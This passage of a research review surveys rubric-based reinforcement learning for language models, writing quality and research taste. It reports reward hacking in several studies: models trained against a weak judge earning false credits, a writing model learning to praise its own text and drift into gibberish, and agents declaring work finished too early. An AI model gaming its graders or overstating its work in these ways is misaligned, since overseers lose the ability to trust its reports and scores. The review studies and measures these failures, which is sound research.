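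An answer that leaves out the safe dose but meets every other criterion would score 4.2 / 5.2, or 0.81. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that fails an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum lets the other criteria make up for it. The rubric also depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the reference answer, so a doctor who gave a different dose would lose the point even if they could defend it.

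### The medicine and science experiment

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, collected about 20,000 questions with reference answers in each field. They had OpenAI models turn each reference answer into a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, by having each copy write 16 answers per question and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge them.

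They tested the medical copies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge marks answers against criteria written by physicians. They tested the science copies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the scores in percent. Where rubrics were specific to the prompt, the scores are for rubrics written by GPT-4o.

| Reward in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
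|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four general criteria, the same for every prompt | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, weighted sum | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, judge's score from 1 to 10 | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The best medical result is 28% higher than with a judge that had no rubric. The best result on GPQA-Diamond, 38.6%, used rubrics from another OpenAI model and is 13% higher, but the trained model's scores varied by about four points between repeated tests. In a revised version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report gains of up to 31% on the medical test and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

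Rubrics gained less than half a point in medicine over a judge that only read the reference answer, so much of their value seems to come from that answer. In another comparison, training with rubrics that o3-mini wrote led to a HealthBench score of 35.9% when it could see the reference answers and 32.4% when it couldn't. Developers who want to train on work for which they have no good answers would be closer to the case without reference answers.

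The judge did better when it read all the criteria and then gave one overall score than when the rubric was scored as a weighted sum. In a separate test, removing the weights made no measurable difference (37.6% against 37.2%), but replacing the prompt-specific criteria with general ones cut the score to 29.0%. So the choice of criteria matters much more than exactly how they are added up.

Rubrics did help weaker judges. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, they raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, close to the 27.9% reached with GPT-4o-mini as judge, also using rubrics. Small judges would make training cheaper if they stayed reliable over a long training run.

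HealthBench somewhat favors this method because it also uses an LLM judge to grade answers against rubrics. A model that has learned to satisfy rubrics will do well on it whether or not a doctor would prefer its answers.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Absolute scores are hard to keep consistent, and training only requires knowing which answers in a group are better. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the judge compare two answers at a time. The judge lists how the two differ, then writes criteria about those differences, following a general guideline that the team refined in advance. It rates the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. Separate programs check requirements such as length limits.

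Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues instead pick one answer at random and compare the other 15 with it.

An in-house Alibaba model averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks when trained with pairwise comparison, 69.4 when the judge scored each answer separately under the same guideline, and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. Only the reward differed between the three runs. Nearly three quarters of pairwise comparison's advantage over the reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model grades writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the score fell by a point. Pairwise comparison may improve the model's judging more than its own answers.

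### Changing the criteria during training

Training on the same criteria for too long can lead to reward hacking. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, by researchers at Oxford and Microsoft, reduces this risk by introducing criteria one at a time. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, so the method needs no stronger model or human feedback. It relies on the generation–verification gap, which means that models are better at judging answers than at producing them.

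The main tests were on creative writing, but the team also trained a model with 4 billion weights on health questions, adding a criterion every 50 steps. Its score on HealthBench rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% with a fixed general rubric and 13.5% with a separate rubric for each prompt. On the subset with criteria that several doctors had confirmed, the score rose by 25.4%, compared with 7.5% with the fixed rubric and 10.5% with the separate rubrics.

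Nearly all of the gains came from the curriculum. With absolute scores instead of pairwise comparisons, they were still 13.4% and 23.9%. The team suggests that comparisons matter less in medicine because a judge can check, for example, whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without looking at another answer. But the team built its 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which makes the benchmark a favorable test.

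### Criteria from experts

Experts are expensive, so it matters how much of their time training requires. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite a customer's question into a better search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained each grade. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question, and checked the LLM judge's scores against the experts' grades before training began.

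The final reward blends the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search finds the answer:

R = a × (search score) + (1 − a) × (rubric score)

where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With this reward, the answers in a group differed in score 44% of the time, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, so the model could learn from almost seven times as many groups. Search results improved by up to 6% or 6.7%, depending on the measure.

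That is a modest improvement for such a large increase in usable groups. The search score also gives partial credit, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from the experts. Although the method is meant for finance, Bansal and colleagues tested it on general questions with known answers.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) evaluates judges by how often they are right and how often they produce ties, because a group of tied answers provides no training signal even if the judge is accurate.

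### Feedback as well as a score

In training, a single score indicates that an answer was poor but not which part was at fault. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, built an environment that provides both kinds of information. Their model, Ant Group's Ling-3.0-Flash, has 124 billion weights and writes small interactive web applications. An application scores 0 if its format or code is invalid and 0.1 if it would fail when run. One that would run scores between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many of the required functions work. The environment also traces each fault to the lines of code that probably caused it.

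When an application scores below its group's average, training penalizes the faulty lines up to three times as strongly as the rest. When it scores above average, training reinforces the faulty lines at normal strength and the other lines slightly more.

After SFT, the model passed 26.85% of MiniAppBench tasks. RL with a pass-or-fail reward raised this only to 27.00%, while RL with the graded reward raised it to 33.00%. Adding the diagnoses raised it further to 41.25%, a larger gain than the graded reward produced. When training also penalized faulty lines in good applications, the pass rate was lower, at 37.00%.

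This is the largest gain among these variants, but a web application is still code. An LLM can often find the line that stops a button from working, but finding the sentence that makes a research plan unconvincing would be much harder, and reviewers might disagree about whether there is such a sentence.

### The Scale AI study of reward hacking

All these methods assume that a higher score means a better answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, tested this assumption in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one copy with a weak judge and another with a strong one.

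The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs substantially more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria but was not used in training. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors favored the model being trained.

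Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the model learned was real. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier but now marked as met, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Field and judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
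| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited criteria were false credits. The true share is probably higher, because a criterion counted as a false credit only if the panel was unanimous. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off. Results were similar for models with 14 or 32 billion weights, where the rate of false credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

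HealthBench scores confirmed the difference between the judges. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6% and was still rising when training ended.

The team collected 53,447 false credits and sorted them by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of what a criterion required, such as one of two facts. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, and training can still exploit those that remain.

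### Complete answers that are worse

The study's other result is more troubling for forecasts, because it doesn't depend on the judge making mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's. When the panel could see the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

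| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Concision | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid, such as false statements. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer mentions, but listing every way an answer could mislead is nearly impossible. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

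This explanation fits the data, but the team didn't test it by retraining with different criteria. The panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots. It agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as people agreed with one another, but people might not share its overall preferences. Still, LLM judges usually favor long answers, so the panel's preference for the original model's shorter ones is fairly strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

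HealthBench's rubrics also put about three quarters of their weight on what an answer contains, and judges without the rubric again preferred the original model. A model's HealthBench score, the main evidence for several of these methods, can therefore rise while its answers get worse.

The rubrics in this study, which another project had generated automatically, may partly explain the result. The damage was also smaller in science, where overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even so, the panel preferred the answers of the science model trained with the strong judge to the original model's on only 37.6% of prompts.

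### Remedies

A better judge is the best-supported remedy for false credits. Better judges should also become cheaper, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and open models already do much better. But a better judge can't help with faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

Developers can also stop training before the damage is done. A panel of leading models can tell them when, at considerable cost. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that uses only the model in training. They show it the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how much less probable the same answers become when it no longer sees the rubric:

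gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In each of the four runs, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's scores gave no indication of when to stop training. The gap probably works as a stopping signal because it is calculated without the judge, so the judge's mistakes can't inflate it. Stopping at its peak limits the loss of quality but doesn't make further training useful.

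Some criteria don't need a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Huawei trained a model that answers questions about images. When a criterion has a definite target, such as the time on a clock, a language model only copies the relevant value from the answer, and a program checks it. The copying model never sees the correct value, so it can't supply it when the answer doesn't. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, which closes the loophole in the bicarbonate example.

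Across three training sets, this method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with ordinary RLVR. Audits also found fewer false credits. But the tasks were ones like reading charts and counting objects, where much of the work has a right answer. Scoring a legal argument would depend far more on the grader's judgment.

Other teams change the rubric during training. *CARE* (2026) compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a strong answer from another source. If the model's answer meets the wording of a criterion but not its intent, an LLM judge corrects the criterion. If both answers are good but one is better, the judge writes a more precise criterion that separates them. This targets the right problem, but it needs strong answers to compare against, which may not exist for the work developers most want to improve.

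A simpler method is to leave out criteria at random so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *Rubric Curriculum RL* tried this on creative writing. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that future work could fix one-sided rubrics by adding penalties for errors and padding. Gunjal and colleagues had already tried criteria about common mistakes, and removing them made no clear difference. They suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. That agrees with the evidence in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models are worse at writing criteria than at applying them, and it suggests that experts will have to stay involved.

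### Do the gains keep growing with compute?

Runway forecasts extend curves from tasks that a program can check, and even those curves flatten eventually. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes them with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, C is the compute spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It scores 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much compute and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. The ceiling depends on the training method, so a better method can raise A as well as approach it with less compute.

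In the middle of such a curve, each doubling of compute improves performance by a similar amount, so a simpler formula using the logarithm of compute fits about as well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested both. Both formulas predicted math scores well up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Forecasters are reasoning about tenfold increases, which are well beyond that range.

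Nobody seems to have published a comparable curve for rubric rewards. The available evidence comes from how scores changed within single training runs.

| Training run | Measure outside training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | HealthBench | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | HealthBench | Still rising at the last checkpoint |
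| *Rubric Curriculum RL*, fixed rubric | Creative writing | Leveled off within a few hundred steps |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL*, changing rubric | Creative writing | Still improving after 1,000 steps |

Two other studies report scores that fell later in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical prompts with an ordinary rubric reward peaked at 31.2% on the hardest HealthBench questions at about step 240. By step 600 it had fallen below that level, while the score used for training kept rising on the same questions, to 72%. A model trained on science prompts fell 22 points from its peak. A much smaller run in *Autorubric* (2026), with 321 training prompts, peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. Its training score also fell, so the cause was more likely unstable training than reward hacking.

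Steps aren't a good measure of compute across studies, because the number of answers per step can vary widely. All the runs were also tiny by the standards of leading developers. In all of them, a poor reward can make the curve turn down, whereas the formula for program-checked rewards only allows it to flatten. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys the field and describes an older finding that, with learned reward models, the gap between measured and true quality grows predictably with the amount of optimization. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before.

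If rubric rewards behave the same way, a tenfold increase in compute helps only if the judges and criteria improve too. The strong judge and the changing rubric both extended the useful part of training, which is some reason for optimism, but neither result shows how much further it can be extended. The Scale AI study also makes the most encouraging row of the table harder to interpret, because the panel preferred the original model's answers to those of the model whose HealthBench score was still rising.

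Grading also takes compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training involved over five million answers. At seven or eight criteria per answer, a rubric run of that size would require about 40 million judgments, each from a language model instead of a simple program. Marking all of an answer's criteria in one pass or using a smaller judge reduces the compute needed, but training exploits small judges most.

### Does rubric training in one field improve others?

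There is little direct evidence on whether training with these rewards carries over to other fields. Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on medicine and their science models on science. *Rubric Dropout* uses new questions in its tests, but they come from the field the model trained on.

Jin and colleagues also tested their model on other kinds of work. After RL on web applications, it gained about two points each on code editing, instruction following, reasoning over long documents and factual reliability, and 0.3 points on competition math. These gains are small compared with the 14.4 points it gained on web applications, and without repeated training runs, some of them could be due to chance. The training did no visible harm on these other tasks. Within web applications, though, performance on one category, tools, fell from 31.6% to 24.1% while the other five improved.

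Yin and colleagues' earlier experiment is more encouraging, because training on chat with a reward model improved math almost as much as training on math did. But their reward model didn't use rubrics, and math seems to benefit from almost any training. A more useful test for the forecasts would be to train a model with medical rubrics and have lawyers grade its legal analysis.

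## Open-ended writing

Writing is probably the clearest test of transfer, because practice at competition math has no obvious connection to prose. It is also a hard test of domain expansion, because no program can check whether an essay is good.

### Reasoning before writing

*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models with versions that answer straight away, using two writing benchmarks. WritingBench has more than 1,200 tasks, from legal documents to fiction, and a language model trained as a critic grades the answers. HelloBench tests several kinds of long text, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers. The table gives scores without and with reasoning on both benchmarks and on two math benchmarks.

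| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 → 71.8 | 78.2 → 79.1 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| HelloBench | 71.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 77.4 → 78.0 |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 92.2 → 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 → 67.3 | 24.6 → 73.9 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Reasoning added 44 to 49 points on the AIME and less than one point on either writing benchmark. All six writing scores rose, so the small benefit may be real. The models had room to improve. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen model scored 7.7 points below GPT-5 on WritingBench, and reasoning narrowed that gap by only 0.9 points.

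Qwen3-8B uses the same weights whether or not its instructions tell it to reason first, so comparing its two scores shows only what reasoning at answer time adds. If RL on math had made it a better writer in general, the score without reasoning would already include that benefit. The other two pairs are separately trained models, so their results mix the effect of reasoning with other differences in training. The table is therefore good evidence against Lambert's early argument that a chain of thought is useful in any subject, but weaker evidence about what RL does to the weights.

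The chains of thought suggest why reasoning helped so little. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in them. On MATH-500, checking the answer and backtracking contributed a lot to correct results. On WritingBench, the models mostly planned and hardly ever checked or backtracked. If the selection account is right, math training should have encouraged both planning and checking. The models could check their work, since they did so in math, but the habit didn't carry over to writing.

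### Training a model to revise

Liu and colleagues then trained this habit directly. To make examples, they had a writer model draft an answer and a judge model score it against a rubric and comment on its faults. The writer model then restated the comments as its own thoughts ("Wait, I found that...") and revised the draft. They kept only revisions that raised the score, and used 3,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

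RL on 5,000 other prompts followed. DeepSeek-V3.1 compared each answer with a strong reference answer, and the answer reward Rₐ was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The same judge graded each passage of self-criticism in the chain of thought. A passage earned 1 if it found a real problem, proposed a sound fix and the final answer carried out that fix. Otherwise it earned −1. The average over all passages is the process reward Rₚ, and the total reward for an answer that wins or ties is

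R = 0.25 Rₐ + 0.75 Rₚ

A losing answer gets zero, while a winning answer with only useless self-criticism gets −0.5, so the scoring puts a lot of weight on the process.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 71.8 |
| RL with the answer reward only | 78.4 |
| SFT on a larger Qwen model's reasoning and answers | 78.8 |
| SFT on the revised answers only | 76.7 |
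| SFT on the revised answers and the self-criticism | 80.7 |
| The same SFT, then RL with the answer reward | 82.2 |
| The same SFT, then RL with both rewards | 83.8 |

The full method gained 12 points, about 20 times as much as switching on reasoning did, and brought a small model to within about two points of GPT-5. Imitating the self-criticism as well as the final answers added four points, so self-criticism itself seems to help. The model also improved at expert translation (from 18.8 to 23.5 for accuracy), although it had trained only on creative writing and research reports. Its math hardly changed, with its AIME 2025 score falling from 67.3 to 64.8, a difference of less than one question in 30.

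But language models wrote the rubrics, gave the rewards and graded the results. Three human experts reviewed the judges' rubric scores on 100 cases and agreed with about 90% of them, but they saw each judge's score and reasons before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. DeepSeek-V3.1 classified 70% of the revisions that had helped on WritingBench as improving general quality, such as completeness, clarity and depth. The Scale AI study of rubric rewards found that answers can get worse even as they become more complete, so a human reader might not see a 12-point improvement.

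### Rewards from the model's own confidence

One approach saves compute by doing without a judge. It rewards a model for its own confidence, meaning the probability the model gives to the tokens it writes, and has had some success in math. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this on writing. The reward for a text is the average of log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token.

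This favors clichés. Suppose three words could come next, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are the natural logarithms of these probabilities: −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. A model that draws words in these proportions gets an average reward of −0.90, while one that always picks the first word gets −0.51. Training therefore pushes the model to always pick the most predictable word, which Wang and colleagues call "triviality bias". It does less harm in math, where the most predictable answer is often the right one.

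Their correction uses two copies of the model, one from before SFT on good writing and one from after it. If p₀ is a token's probability before that training and p its probability afterwards, the new reward is

r = log p + k (1 − p)^λ log(p / p₀)

where k and λ are positive constants. The added term rewards words that the good writing made more likely, and the factor (1 − p)^λ shrinks it for words that were already a safe choice. In the example, let k and λ both be 1. Suppose SFT left the first word at 0.6 but raised the third from 0.01 to 0.1. The first word still earns −0.51, but the third now earns −0.23, so the less predictable word has become the better choice.

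The gains from RL were modest. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 57.7 across WritingBench's six domains before further training and 68.0 after SFT. RL with plain confidence as the reward raised this to 70.0, and RL with the corrected reward raised it to 71.5. The correction helped most in literature and the arts, where clichés presumably do the most harm. In that domain, plain confidence lowered the score of another model, DeepWriter-8B, from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected reward raised it to 74.2.

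Wang and colleagues also had three leading language models pick out exceptionally good sentences. Rewards based on plain confidence were slightly lower for these sentences than for ordinary ones, while the corrected rewards were higher. But using the corrected reward to pick the same number of sentences from each text would have found only 36% of the models' choices. The team acknowledges that such methods are inherently limited because they make better use of abilities the model already has. They are therefore a poor basis for a forecast that spans many further tenfold increases in compute.

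### A judge that compares drafts

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a pairwise judge, as the same Alibaba team later did in the Open Rubric System. In *Writing-Zero* too, the judge writes its own criteria and compares each text with one picked at random from the same group. A text earns 1 if it beats the random one and −1 otherwise.

The team trained Qwen3-32B-Base, mostly on Chinese writing, with either this judge or an ordinary reward model. They tested the resulting models on WritingBench and on 211 requests of their own. They graded the responses to those 211 requests with a separate reward model, which they found to agree well with human readers.

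| Reward in training | WritingBench | Team's own test |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model that scored 8.87, the highest WritingBench score in the paper, gave answers that had started to degenerate into gibberish. It had also learned to praise its own writing, and on average 22% of each text explained how well it met the request, compared with 4% for the model trained with the pairwise judge. R²-Write's main result comes from the same benchmark, which is another reason for caution about that result, although its model also improved on research reports graded by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

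Jia and colleagues also used human graders to evaluate texts from an SFT model that had been trained further with the pairwise judge. Compared with the original SFT model, the further-trained model had 47 wins and 13 losses, a clear improvement, though the graders called the other 106 cases, nearly two thirds, ties. Compared with the same SFT model trained with the ordinary reward model, it had 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties. Chance alone would produce a split between wins and losses at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

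### Judges and readers disagree

The *Writing-Zero* experiments also show that many judges are poor at predicting which writing people prefer. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the text that people preferred, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Judge | General test (RewardBench) | Creative and professional writing | Everyday writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, an open reward model | 95.1% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
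| Skywork-Reward, an open reward model | 94.3% | 56.4% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 53.0% | 46.8% |
| The team's pairwise judge | 87.4% | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| The team's ordinary reward model | 92.9% | 64.7% | 62.8% |

The writing was in Chinese, but both open reward models got about 91% on a Chinese version of the general test, so the language doesn't explain the low scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better.

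The most accurate judge in the table also produced the gibberish, so agreement with people on ordinary pairs of texts is a poor guide to how well a judge resists reward hacking.

Some of the low accuracy may come from disagreement among readers, which Wang and colleagues note is common when people grade writing. Suppose 70% of readers prefer one text in each pair. A judge that always chose the majority's favorite would match a randomly chosen reader only 70% of the time, and two readers would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An accuracy of 65% could therefore be close to the best possible. To find out, researchers would need several readers' opinions on every pair.

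Disagreement among readers also limits what RL can achieve. Training on readers' average preferences should remove faults that nearly everyone dislikes, but it gives a model little reason to write something that a few readers would love and most would not.

### What readers think of frontier models

Arena, a website for comparing AI models, has the largest collection of blind human judgments. A visitor enters a request, receives answers from two models and votes before learning the models' names. The visitor can also mark both answers as bad. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) analyzed how often visitors did this when both models were among the top 25.

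The overall dissatisfaction rate fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after o1, and most recently to about 9%. In math it started at 25–27% and fell sharply. It also fell in creative writing, but less steeply. So readers became more satisfied with models' creative writing while developers were putting so much effort into math and code.

That is compatible with modest transfer, but developers were also training on writing directly and improving their models in other ways. The requests also changed, and Gostev warns that people may ask for harder things as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. The voters are whoever visits the site, so professional editors might see a different trend.

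Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* describes Lambert's disappointment with models' prose after using them to help with a technical book. Lambert had expected far more progress on non-fiction by 2026, saw "a surprising lack of generalization", and noted that some of the models best known for their writing, such as GPT-4.5, were already quite old. This is one expert's impression, but Lambert had publicly predicted in early 2025 that the gains from reasoning training would spread.

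### Whether training on code makes prose worse

Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator goes further in the firm's *Requests for Startups*, claiming that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at code and math, and that the same rewards cause both changes. Friedman offers no data and was looking to fund companies that would fix the problem.

The best evidence for a change of this kind is *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), a linguistic study of conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. It counted constructions that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. All nine models used rare word combinations more often than human writers did. They also more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need living ones, as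 when an asymmetry "bites". In conversation, most of the models stacked more nouns together and put related words further apart.

Clark and colleagues checked whether the subject matter was responsible by translating the models' sentences into Japanese and back. The translations kept the meaning but used most of these constructions less often. The differences were smaller for essays than for conversations and coding sessions, so the problem may be less serious in the kind of writing the benchmarks test. The study counted constructions and did not test how well people understood the texts.

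Clark and colleagues suspect that training on math and code is the cause, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person can follow them, and because limits on length favor dense wording. In the Olmo family of open models, rare word combinations were more common in the instruction-trained model than in the base model, and more common still in the reasoning model. That fits their explanation, but the versions differ in more than their math and code training.

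In a small experiment, they also used RL to train a model with 1.5 billion weights to turn structured data into English sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to leave out optional words such as "that", even in constructions it hadn't trained on. It rarely extended this preference for brevity to unrelated constructions. Only one of the four types tested showed the effect, and only when nothing held the model close to its starting point.

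This shows that a length penalty can change a model's style, but not that training on math and code does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during RL on math and code, so the pressure for dense wording would have to come from length limits that developers add.

Writing could also get worse simply because developers put their effort elsewhere. The cause matters for forecasts. If training on code damages prose, more of it will make the problem worse, but if developers have neglected writing, they can decide to work on it. One result from Clark and colleagues favors neglect, the more hopeful explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and eight of those differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

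## Research judgment and taste

A reader can judge an essay in minutes, but a research decision may take years to prove right or wrong. Researchers call skill at such decisions "research taste". *TastyBench*, a benchmark that tries to measure it in language models, defines it as the intuition and judgment behind open-ended research decisions where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It has several parts:

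- choosing a question, which includes noticing when an odd result deserves its own project;
- designing a test that can distinguish between competing explanations;
- reading an ambiguous result;
- knowing when to stop, because the work is good enough or is going nowhere.

*TastyBench* calls the first of these "strategic" taste and the next two "tactical" taste, and leaves open how closely the two go together.

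### Why taste is hard to reward

Waiting years for each result is impractical in training. Even a developer who did wait would learn little about the questions the model rejected, since nobody would have worked on them.

Asking experts is faster, but they often disagree. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) cite an analysis of 48 studies that found agreement of 0.17 between peer reviewers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Gong, Li and Zhou asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort management research ideas into four levels of quality, agreement was only about 0.05.

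The value of a research question also depends on whether another group answers it first and whether the field's standards change. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015–2020 to predict the prestige of the journal that published each idea. On papers from after mid-2025, it rated about 50% too many ideas as exceptional, which the team attributes to tougher competition for space in top journals.

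### Greenblatt's claim about where taste comes from

In the Redwood Research post on easy-to-verify software tasks, Greenblatt argues that models have quite bad taste in many fields, especially those where RL is difficult, and that their taste is improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. Greenblatt attributes this to taste coming mostly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and carrying over poorly to other fields. In fields where developers do little RL, taste would then improve only as fast as pretraining, which Greenblatt thinks is perhaps two to three times slower than overall AI progress. In the earlier toy calculation, this would mean a low transfer ratio for taste.

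The evidence is mostly personal experience. Greenblatt built a system to automate AI safety experiments, and it completed parts of fairly straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. The models made somewhat bad choices or rated something as good when it wasn't, and Greenblatt often compensated by having them work far more thoroughly than a person with good taste would need to. On large software projects, they tended to treat the work as finished before trying any serious improvements.

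These trials are decent evidence that models had poor taste in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about where taste comes from. Greenblatt offers the explanation only as "one story" and also suspects that some of the apparent stupidity is really misalignment or the result of bad RL incentives. Greenblatt also says that unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026 could improve taste quickly.

Others can test this claim. If it is right, models that lead on agentic tasks will not necessarily lead on tests of taste, and training a model's judgment in one field should do little to improve its judgment in another.

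### Tests of taste

*TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, as a stand-in for how much the paper helped its field. It covers 38 papers from early 2024 on RL for language models, all of which proposed better algorithms for math, coding and reasoning. A model summarized each paper's idea without its results, and other models then compared the ideas in pairs. *TastyBench* checks the resulting ranking of the papers against their ranking by citation velocity.

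Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, even when the prompt told them to predict citation velocity. Longer summaries didn't help much. The team concluded that the models' taste wasn't superhuman, but didn't call it subhuman because no people had taken the test. They also suspect the measure is flawed. Papers may be cited because their authors are famous or had access to compute, and a set of published papers leaves out ideas that failed. With only 38 papers, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.3 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance.

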